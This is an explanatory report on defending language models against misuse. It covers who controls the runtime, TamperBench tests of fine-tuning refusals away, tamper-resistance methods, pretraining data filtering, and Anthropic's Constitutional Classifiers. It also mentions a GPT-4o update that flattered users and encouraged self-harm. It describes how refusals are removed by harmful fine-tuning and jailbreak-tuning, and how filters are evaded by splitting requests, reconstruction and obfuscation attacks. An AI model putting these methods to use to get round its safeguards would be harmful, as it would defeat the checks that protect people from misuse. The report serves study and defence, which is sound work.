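# Refusal training, filters and task fine-tuning as defences against language model misuse when the deployer controls the runtime

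## Who controls the running model, and what each defence needs

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language or computer code. Its abilities come from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and whoever runs it chooses the software around it.

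The abilities that make language models useful also let people misuse them, for example to write phishing emails or malicious code, or to get help building a weapon. Developers commonly respond by training the model to refuse harmful requests, putting filters around it, or fine-tuning a general model for one task. Most work on these defences assumes that the developer also runs the model, but many models now run on rented servers or office PCs, under the control of the organisation that uses them. How well a defence works there depends on who controls the running model and what the defence needs from that party.

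### Who is involved, and what counts as misuse

Suppose a hospital builds a note-taking assistant on a downloaded model and runs it on rented servers. The company that trained the model and designed its safeguards is the developer. The hospital, which puts the model to use, is the deployer. The doctor typing requests is the end user, and the company that owns the servers is the cloud host. One party can fill several roles. For example, a student running a model on a laptop is both deployer and end user. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls on running models, adds the fine-tuner, who trains a finished model further and so changes its weights. The fine-tuner may be the deployer or a third party whose altered version the deployer downloads.

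The runtime is the hardware and software on which the model answers requests, including any filters and logs. It is developer-controlled if only the developer, or a host acting for the developer, can change the code, weights and filters, and deployer-controlled if the deployer can change them.

Misuse usually means harmful content. A developer can decide in advance that its model should not explain how to make a nerve agent, and that rule suits almost every customer. *SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) also counts unauthorised tasks, which are uses that the developer has not permitted a given deployer, whether or not the content is harmful. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital needs a model's diagnostic ability but should not have its coding ability. A clerk there who asks for a spreadsheet macro is making a harmless but unauthorised request. In another example, a household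 device's permissions should narrow when a child picks it up.

The motive is partly commercial, since a developer that licenses its model task by task loses income when customers use it for tasks they haven't paid for. The other motive is safety, because a model that cannot write code cannot write malicious code, however someone phrases the request. Wang and colleagues also count harmless but unlicensed use as "abuse". That label is debatable, but the wider definition changes what a defence has to do. Refusal training and most filters are designed to block harmful content, not harmless requests outside the licence, such as one for a spreadsheet macro.

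### How the defences work

Refusal training changes the model's weights. After its first round of training, a model has broad abilities but has not learned to refuse requests. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes the usual method. Developers collect example conversations, including polite refusals to give bomb-making instructions, and train the model to imitate them. Human raters then compare alternative answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Some developers use another AI system as the rater and give it written principles to judge by.

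Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests but leaves its undesirable knowledge and capabilities in place. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists this as a weakness and reports that a little more training on hostile examples can undo the safety training. Carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, can get past the refusals without any change to the weights. Developers cannot simply train models to refuse more, because an overcautious model also turns away ordinary medical questions.

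A filter is a separate classifier that checks requests, answers or both, and the software around the model blocks whatever scores as harmful. The simplest version is a second language model instructed to judge whether a text is harmful. It is quick to set up, but each check takes computing time and delays the answer. A classifier trained for the purpose can use less computing power at scale, and it can check an answer while the model is still producing it, so that the software can stop the answer partway. A probe, a very small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, uses even less computing power but generally needs retraining for each new model version.

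Every filter has a threshold set by the operator, and a stricter setting catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people can evade prompted classifiers by splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking steps or spreading it across accounts. Human reviewers can catch some of what the software misses, but review is slow and reduces privacy. Filters and human review don't change the model's weights, so a copy of the model runs just as well without them.

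In task fine-tuning, a developer or deployer trains a general model further on data for a single purpose. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) gives coding, reasoning and mathematics as typical purposes. As a defence, this is meant to leave the deployer with fewer abilities to misuse, because they receive only a coding model, for example, rather than a general one. But the training rewards good performance on the chosen task and does not penalise the model for staying good at everything else. Wang and colleagues' main objection is that task fine-tuning therefore preserves the abilities a deployer should have without strictly limiting the others.

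Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. If the examples cover only one field, the smaller model may never acquire the larger model's knowledge of other fields. The Frontier Model Forum imagines a model that excels at medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge needed for biological weapons. It classes the idea as exploratory, because nobody knows how hard it would be to add the missing knowledge. A developer would also have to build and maintain a separate model for each use.

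### Four places a model can run

Whether these defences work depends on who has the weights, who can read the requests and answers, who can change a filter, and who can stop a customer from using the model.

| Setting | Who holds the weights | Who sees the traffic, besides the end user | Who can update a filter | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Developer | Developer, and the customer | Developer | Developer |
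| A closed model sold through another company's cloud | Cloud host or developer; the customer has no copy | Cloud host or developer, depending on the arrangement, and the customer | Whichever of the two operates the model | Cloud host, and the developer where it operates the model |
| An open-weight model on rented servers | Deployer, on the host's machines | Deployer | Deployer | The host can end the rental; nobody can withdraw the copy |
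| A model on the deployer's own hardware | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Nobody outside the deployer's organisation |

A developer's view of traffic is limited even on its own service. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that approved customers can arrange for it to keep none. For those customers, a developer can still automatically filter each request as it arrives, but it has no record to search afterwards.

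The arrangements for closed models in another company's cloud vary a good deal. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models from many developers through Bedrock. The models are kept in accounts that their developers cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS looks for breaches of its own terms and the developers' terms, and can suspend customers, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For some recent versions of Anthropic's Claude models, AWS stores the requests and answers, and its staff may review them. Anthropic does not receive them, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

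Microsoft also sells Claude on its Azure cloud, but there Anthropic itself operates the model and processes the data, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. InfoQ (2026), citing Microsoft's documentation, reports that automatic safeguards can flag content for review by Anthropic's Trust and Safety team. Microsoft also offers an option under which Anthropic retains nothing after answering. A bank that buys Claude through a cloud provider may therefore have its flagged requests reviewed by Amazon, by Anthropic, or possibly by nobody. The bank cannot open the weights or switch off the operator's safeguards on either cloud.

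An open-weight model on a rented server may sit in the same building as those services, but the deployer is its administrator. The deployer chose the model, installed it and can edit every file. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes people running open weights "on their own computers or cloud accounts" without distinguishing the two by who has control. Wang and colleagues likewise count private clouds, along with local PCs, as local deployment. The host of a rented server can still check who its customers are and end a rental, and policy researchers have proposed requiring cloud companies to make those checks. But the deployer can take the same weights to another host.

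*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these things with a copy that someone else has downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After an April 2025 update, outside evaluators found that GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users but doesn't remove existing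 copies.

Developers can learn something indirectly about how people use those copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests studying abuse of similar hosted models, examining modified versions that people post in public, and sharing warnings between organisations. It concedes that these methods still leave gaps in what developers know. Downloadable models are also capable enough to matter. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model in the company's own August 2025 tests of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

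### What the usual defences take for granted

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions: that "constraints on user interactions should be honestly enforced", and that the developer has the resources and ability to adjust the model against types of misuse defined in advance. A developer running its own service can come close to meeting both. It operates its own filters, and it can spread the cost of training across its customers because one list of forbidden content serves nearly all of them.

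In Wang and colleagues' threat model, the deployer is the adversary and has full access to the model's files. The assumption of honest enforcement fails because the deployer would be policing itself. The assumption about cost fails because each deployer may need a different set of permitted tasks, and that set may change. A developer that makes a separate version for each set pays more with every set it adds. Ten tasks that can each be allowed or forbidden give 1,024 combinations. Fine-tuning and distillation are also hard to reverse, so when a hospital buys an extra permission, the developer has to prepare and send another model. Wang and colleagues conclude that controls should act on what the model is able to do, which is the idea behind their proposal to encrypt parts of the weights.

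The argument fits filters well but refusal training only loosely. Refusals do not depend on anyone's honest enforcement, because the refusal behaviour is in the weights, and a deployer who downloads the model and changes nothing gets one that still refuses. Hostile prompts can get past refusals, as Wang and colleagues object, but they can do so on the developer's own service too. Holding the weights also lets the deployer alter them. It is therefore clearer to give each defence its own condition.

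A filter works only if the deployer runs it honestly, so it offers no protection against a deployer who wants the harmful answer. Casper and colleagues describe external filters as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model, and often the deployer can simply not install one. Some filters are optional on hosted services too. Ansari notes that OpenAI offers its moderation classifier as a separate service, which customers can choose to call before or after the main request. An honest deployer may welcome such a tool and run it carefully.

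Refusal training relies on the weights staying unmodified. Casper and colleagues cite research in which even benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour, so a company that trains a model on its own customer records may weaken the refusals by accident. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* analyses mixing safety examples into the new training data and keeping the new weights close to the old ones as remedies. These help a careful deployer but don't stop a hostile one, because whoever fine-tunes the model chooses whether to use them.

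The number of deployers who would tamper on purpose is harder to estimate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users lack the skill or the incentive. However, one skilled person can tamper with a model and share the result. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Tests such as TamperBench measure how much of a model's refusal behaviour survives deliberate changes.

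Task fine-tuning works as a defence only if it removes the model's other abilities. If they survive, the deployer can use them just by prompting the model. Whether they disappear depends more on the training than on who controls the runtime, and a developer's own single-purpose model can retain them just as easily. If an ability has been removed, control matters again because a deployer who holds the weights can try to train it back in, or can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, as the Frontier Model Forum warns about methods that limit capability.

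Ansari draws a similar division from the regulator's side. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards in the weights. Rules enforced by the serving software may survive fine-tuning unless the same person controls that software, and account bans or separate classifiers survive unless that person also controls the platform. A deployer running the model on its own hardware controls the weights, the serving software and the platform. Ansari rates 20 monitoring, verification and enforcement measures against different adversaries, and finds 13 adequate against an end user with few resources but none adequate against a state-level deployer. The number drops because most of the measures need the operator to cooperate. These ratings are one author's judgements from documents and published research, and were not tested with attacks.

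### An invented example of layered defences

Developers combine defences because each one lets something through. The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic, and they describe no real system. Suppose a developer's service receives 10,000 harmful requests. The model refuses 95% of them, which leaves 500. A filter catches 98% of those 500, or 490, so ten harmful requests get an answer:

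0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

A deployer who downloads the same model can leave out the filter with almost no effort. The refusals still work, but 500 of the 10,000 requests get an answer instead of ten. If the deployer also removes the refusals, nearly all 10,000 get an answer, and the remaining limit is what the model learned in training.

The filter's 98% catch rate applies to requests that have already got past the refusals. These are likely to include the best-disguised requests, so a developer cannot substitute the filter's catch rate on ordinary harmful requests. If the filter caught only 80% of the requests that reached it, 1% of the original requests would get through, ten times as many as at 98%.

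Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If attempts are independent, which is a simplification, someone who makes 1,000 attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer suspends the account after 20 attempts, that falls to about 2% per account, though the person may open another. Without the filter, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, so someone who makes 100 attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer also has no account to suspend when the model runs on the deployer's own machine.

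These calculations do not include the hospital clerk's spreadsheet macro. The request is harmless, so a general-purpose model complies and a filter for harmful content lets it through. A filter could enforce the hospital's licence if someone set it to block code as well. That would be far cheaper than training a separate model, but on its own servers the hospital would be responsible for keeping the setting on.

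## Refusal training in downloadable models: the TamperBench tests

A downloaded model keeps its refusals until someone changes the weights. Researchers have measured how much work it takes to train the refusals out and whether developers can make that harder.

### Why refusals can be trained away

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first round of training in which it learns to predict text from the internet, books and code. Refusal training comes later, uses far less data and leaves that knowledge in place. Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), write that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that hardly change, and that a little more training on a suitable task brings the hidden abilities back.

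Fine-tuning works the same way whoever does it. In each training step, software runs the model on a small batch of examples, measures how far its predictions are from the example responses, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The developer's examples pair harmful requests with refusals. Anyone with the weights can continue training on examples that pair such requests with answers, and each step then shifts the weights towards answering. This takes little training because the model doesn't have to learn the subject again. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs far fewer computing resources than changing every weight, because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals alone.

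The attacker also benefits from acting after the developer. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further* that the developer acts once, before release, while the attacker controls every later change and decides how long to keep training. A developer that sells fine-tuning on its own service can inspect the customer's data, limit the training and repair the model afterwards, but any protection for a downloaded copy has to be in the weights at release.

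### How the benchmark works

Researchers used to test tamper-resistant models with different attacks, data and measures, which made their results hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test. It assumes the worst case, in which the attacker has full access to the weights and wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still competent.

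The TamperBench tests covered 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters (weights). The models come from Meta's Llama 3 family, Alibaba's Qwen3 family and the French company Mistral. Some are base models, which have only been pretrained. Others are post-trained, meaning the developer has trained them further to follow instructions and, in many cases, to refuse harmful ones. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack.

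The benchmark has nine classes of tampering. Two represent accidental tampering and fine-tune the model on harmless data, either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA. Three fine-tune it on harmful data, one by updating all the weights, one by using LoRA, and one by training in a second language. Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with a particular type of jailbreak prompt. The last is the embedding attack, which alters the model's internal representation of a prompt while the model runs, without changing the weights.

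Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials of each fine-tuning attack on each model, using software to search for the most damaging training settings. They kept the embedding attack at fixed settings because each run took seven to eight times as much compute.

After each trial, a language model acting as judge scored the tested model's answers to a set of harmful requests using StrongREJECT. The scores run from 0 to 1 and reflect whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. The researchers also gave the tested model 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They threw out any trial in which the MMLU-Pro score fell by more than 10% of its starting value, so a model that began at 45% had to score at least 40.5%. Each reported result is the highest harmfulness score among the remaining trials.

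Without that limit, the search tends to select models that have lost much of their general capability. When Hossain and colleagues ran it to maximise harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged would be little use to anyone, though it may refuse nothing.

### Results on 21 models

Every model had at least one attack that took its harmfulness score above 0.74 while keeping its general ability within the limit. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The six malicious fine-tuning attacks gave similar results:

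| Attack class | Mean harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, all weights | 0.82 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 |
| Harmful fine-tuning in a second language | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style modulation | 0.76 |

The competing-objectives attack was the most damaging for 14 of the 21 models, but any of the six attacks would usually have done nearly as much damage. The embedding attack had a milder effect on the 7-to-8-billion-parameter models. Even harmless fine-tuning raised the scores.

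The smallest models scored lower. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks, against 0.84 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The smaller model scored lower mostly because its answers were vaguer and less convincing, rather than because it resisted tampering better. After tampering, the two models refused at about the same rate, 12% and 10%.

Post-training had opposite effects in two of the families. In Qwen3, the post-trained models resisted attacks slightly better than their base versions. Under malicious attacks, Qwen3-4B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its base model, and it still refused 15% of requests, compared with 9%. In Llama 3, the post-trained models usually ended up more harmful than their base versions. The gap was clearest at 1 billion parameters, where the post-trained version refused less often (12% versus 20%) and gave more specific answers.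 At 8 billion parameters, both versions refused 10% of requests and had almost the same scores.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that instruction training made the Llama models better at following requests in general, and that this skill survived the tampering. The reason for the Qwen3 result is less clear because Alibaba has not disclosed the details of its safety training. The practical difference is small, as Qwen3-4B's worst-case score was 0.85, against 0.89 for its base model.

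Larger models resisted attack no better in a smaller set of tests. Hossain and colleagues ran 30 trials per attack on Qwen3-32B (32 billion parameters) and Llama-3-70B-Instruct (70 billion). Harmful LoRA fine-tuning with only 64 examples took Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and the Llama model to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the same families' 8-billion-parameter models. The competing-objectives attack took Qwen3-32B to 0.88, about the same as Qwen3-8B. These runs covered one or two attacks per model, and none of the tests included a model as large as gpt-oss-120b.

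### Compliance and real-world harm

A StrongREJECT score of 0.9 means that the judge found the answers compliant, specific and convincing. The tests did not check whether following the answers would work, and a model with 8 billion parameters can write a laboratory protocol that is detailed, confident and wrong. A high score is better evidence of potential harm for phishing emails, where convincing text is most of what the criminal needs, than for biological weapons, which also require accurate knowledge, materials and laboratory skill.

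The MMLU-Pro limit only partly closes this gap. Hossain and colleagues compared several tests across 48 combinations of model and attack, and found that scores on most general tests fell when MMLU-Pro scores fell. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, did not follow this pattern. A tampered model that keeps its MMLU-Pro score may therefore have lost some of the ability that matters for biological misuse, or never had it.

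The scores also depend on which model judges the responses. The figures above come from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, which applied written criteria. When Hossain and colleagues used a smaller model fine-tuned for judging, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score under malicious attacks dropped from 0.85 to 0.76. The comparisons between models stayed largely the same, so they are more reliable than any single score. The tests give strong evidence that a deployer can remove refusals from models of this size and keep them competent, but they do not measure how much more damage a person could do with the modified model.

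### Training a model to resist tampering

Before releasing a model, developers can try to make its refusals harder to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential early method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). During training, TAR simulates attacks meant to remove the refusals.

The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. The training software then repeatedly makes a trial copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, and measures how safe it is afterwards. It uses that measurement to adjust the original weights so that the next simulated attack achieves less. The aim is to find weights θ that make this total as small as possible:

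λ₁ × average of L_safety(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_general(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. L_safety, averaged over several kinds of attack, is a penalty that grows as the attacked model becomes less safe. L_general is a penalty for getting worse at ordinary text, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. TAR penalises unsafe behaviour in the model an attacker would end up with, rather than in the model as released, as ordinary safety training does.

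TAR approximates the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, because calculating exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of many later training steps may be infeasible. The choice of safety penalty also mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's prediction error, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker soon recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they had more success training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word. For refusals, they trained it to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer.

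"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps. TAR also made the model less capable, lowering its accuracy on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, changes a model's activations, the patterns of numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next layer. O'Brien and colleagues explain that it does this by training small LoRA add-ons at several layers. The training aims to keep activations for harmless text the same and to point those for harmful text in a direction unrelated to the original one, so that later layers can't use them. The model then tends to become incoherent when it generates a harmful answer. Most of the original weights don't change, however, which may be why further training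 restores the harmful behaviour so easily. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective.

### How the defended models fared

The five hardened Llama models in TamperBench were each trained with a different method. Two of the methods are TAR and circuit breaking. The other three are ReFAT, which simulates the removal of refusals during training; LAT, which trains against disturbances to the model's activations; and CRL, which extends circuit breaking by training the model to group its internal representations of harmful prompts together. Hossain and colleagues used the weights published by each method's inventors, so the results can't be due to errors in reimplementing the methods.

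After malicious tampering, the ReFAT, LAT, CRL and circuit-breaking models refused about 9% to 13% of requests, similar to the undefended model's 10%. CRL helped against harmless fine-tuning, where its average harmfulness score was 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, but both averaged 0.85 under malicious attacks.

TAR was the partial exception. Its model still refused 38% of requests after malicious tampering, and its worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But TAR also made the model much less capable. Before any attack, it scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the drop came from a failure to follow the answer format, and more lenient marking raised the score to 24%. The other four hardened models all scored at least 40%.

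Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions and applied each to three models with 8 billion parameters. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the seven (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended score. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. The seventh, TAR, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

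Some of these methods were designed for a weaker attacker, so Hossain and colleagues also tried an attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned two of the defences to resist it. Booster then lowered the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full LoRA attack, the score was still 0.82 or higher with every version of both defences. Booster may be useful to a company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers, because the company can hold customers to limits like those in the weaker test, but a deployer with a downloaded copy can train for longer.

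Zloczower and colleagues reviewed 15 defences and argue that each was designed against a limited attack, such as a short simulated one or a small change to the weights. They then applied six of the defences to four models and trained each defended model on harmful examples for 3,375 steps at three learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights. All 72 runs made the model more harmful. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

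One defence, VAA, did hold on one model, Zephyr-7B, keeping its harmfulness score below 0.07 throughout. However, the defended model started with a score of only 0.425 on general tests, compared with 0.664 for the undefended version. In some other runs, the model became more harmful but lost general ability, which would also make it less useful to an attacker. Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between the defences may be chance.

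This pattern is common in the field. Casper and colleagues report that inventors often say their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best independently confirmed result is several hundred training steps. Part of this gap may come from the difference in units, since 10,000 examples take 625 steps at 16 examples per step. However, Hossain and colleagues describe the original claims as thousands or tens of thousands of steps. Zloczower and colleagues also cite independent tests by Qi and colleagues, who found that changes as minor as a different random seed or training schedule could defeat TAR and another defence.

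### Removing the knowledge before training

All these methods try to block access to something the model has already learned. A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, which leaves less for an attacker to recover. This doesn't depend on the runtime, so a deployer can't switch it off. TamperBench's published results don't cover data filtering, because Hossain and colleagues tested only defences based on refusal.

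O'Brien and colleagues ran the best-known test. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered versions. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might concern biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two of the keywords, about 8% of the total. For the milder filter, they used a classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

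The filtered models did much worse on questions related to biological weapons, and scored at chance on the version of the test that is hardest to answer by guessing. Their general abilities showed no decline. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with circuit breaking did. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore any of the missing knowledge.

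Rathi and Radford (2026) refined the method in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by removing individual words and phrases rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At that size, a filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. An attacker also needed 13 times as much fine-tuning data to restore the filtered model's medical ability as to restore it after RMU, a leading method for making a finished model "unlearn" a subject.

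Rathi and Radford found that filtering training data can improve refusals, even though a model that knows nothing of a subject could fail to recognise it. After the same refusal training, a model trained on data with medical words removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not refuse other questions notably more often. Filtering out whole documents worked badly here, because the resulting model also refused many unrelated requests.

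Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical text, which made the model worse at predicting it. At about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to make the model predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1 billion.

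Even the larger figure is only 0.01% of the text used in pretraining. It is also far below the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' test, but the two studies measure recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi stop counting tokens once the model predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does, while O'Brien and colleagues test whether their models can answer specialised questions. O'Brien and colleagues' models were also nearly seven times larger and had far more pretraining.

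The financial barrier is low on either measure. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks would cost about $50 in rented computing time. Maiwald and colleagues also tested models trained on protein sequences rather than ordinary text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and fine-tuning on the missing sequences reversed this. The fine-tuning cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, which is encouraging for developers, but it was almost nothing for the smallest models.

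These estimates assume that the attacker has suitable data. Viral protein sequences are available in public databases, but a good collection of text on biological weapons may be much harder to put together. O'Brien and colleagues think this could become the main obstacle. They note that the research dataset and test questions they used, which cover only harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody has yet measured how much poorer data would slow an attacker down.

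An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held once the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The danger is limited because someone who has found the right document could also read it without a model's help. The same weakness can be useful on a developer's own service, because the developer can release a model that lacks the knowledge and connect it to a specialist database for trusted customers.

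*International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as using abusive language needs no special knowledge. Results can also depend on how a developer filters. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one version of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss.

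Filtering training data can do little against phishing, because phishing relies on ordinary persuasive writing. For computer security, Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit a model's ability to attack systems without also limiting its ability to defend them. Removing everything about software vulnerabilities would probably make the model poor at finding and fixing them.

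## Filters run by the developer: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can leave a dangerous subject in the training data and put a filter around the model instead. Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers and has published their design, their drawbacks and the results of paid attempts to break them. The published tests concern help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

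### From written rules to a trained filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. It starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the filter should block and allow. (Anthropic uses the same word for a separate document that describes Claude's values.) For chemical weapons, the blocked list covers obtaining, making and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals. The allowed list includes school chemistry, common medicines and cleaning products, which helps keep the filter from blocking chemistry in general.

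Language models then turn the lists into training examples. A model with no refusal training writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any refusals. Software translates and rewords the examples and combines them with known jailbreak techniques. A model also generates new attacks, and contractors supply ordinary harmless text. Fine-tuning on all this turns a general language model into a classifier. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the lists and generate new examples without first collecting cases of real misuse.

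The first version used two classifiers. One read the request and could block it before the model answered. The other estimated, after each token the model generated, how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the software stopped the answer.

The output classifier has to stop an answer before the user sees anything harmful. Sharma and colleagues took about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and cut each one that the classifier blocked at the point where the software would have stopped it. In 117 cases, about 1.2% of the attempts, the text the user would already have seen was harmful. The surrounding software can also fail. During one test, a bug delivered up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and for a while a participant appeared to have beaten the filter completely.

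### The January 2025 version

Sharma and colleagues tested two rather different systems, and their best-known results do not all come from the same one.

The first was a prototype built to be hard to break, with classifiers made from the same model they were guarding, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break it, for rewards of up to $15,000. Their task was to get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons, and none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

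The second system used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Participants in the bounty programme did not attack this system. The low refusal figure depends on the system's narrow rules. With the improved method and the wider CBRN rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

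Most of the extra cost came from processing prompts, which made up about 97% of the text that the classifiers processed in the traffic Sharma and colleagues sampled. The average request was 19,323 tokens long, including any earlier conversation and documents, and the average answer was 607 tokens. The 23.7% figure is estimated from Anthropic's list prices rather than measured on its servers.

Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, because making a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a 50-step process in which each step succeeds 95% of the time with fully detailed help and 50% of the time with partial help. Their best attacker's results suggest full detail for 60% of steps and partial detail for the rest, which gives:

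0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77 per step

The chance of completing all 50 steps is then 0.77⁵⁰, or about 0.0002%, compared with 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, for someone with an unguarded model. In real projects, people can repeat a failed step or look something up, so the true reduction is probably much smaller.

### A cheaper filter that uses the model's own activations

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that later testing exposed two weaknesses. Reconstruction attacks scatter a harmful question through innocent-looking material and have the model reassemble it. Obfuscation attacks get the model to answer in disguised language that can look harmless to anyone who has not seen the request. The disguise also makes the model less useful to the attacker. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 74% to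 49% and 32%. The gap between the two attacks' scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

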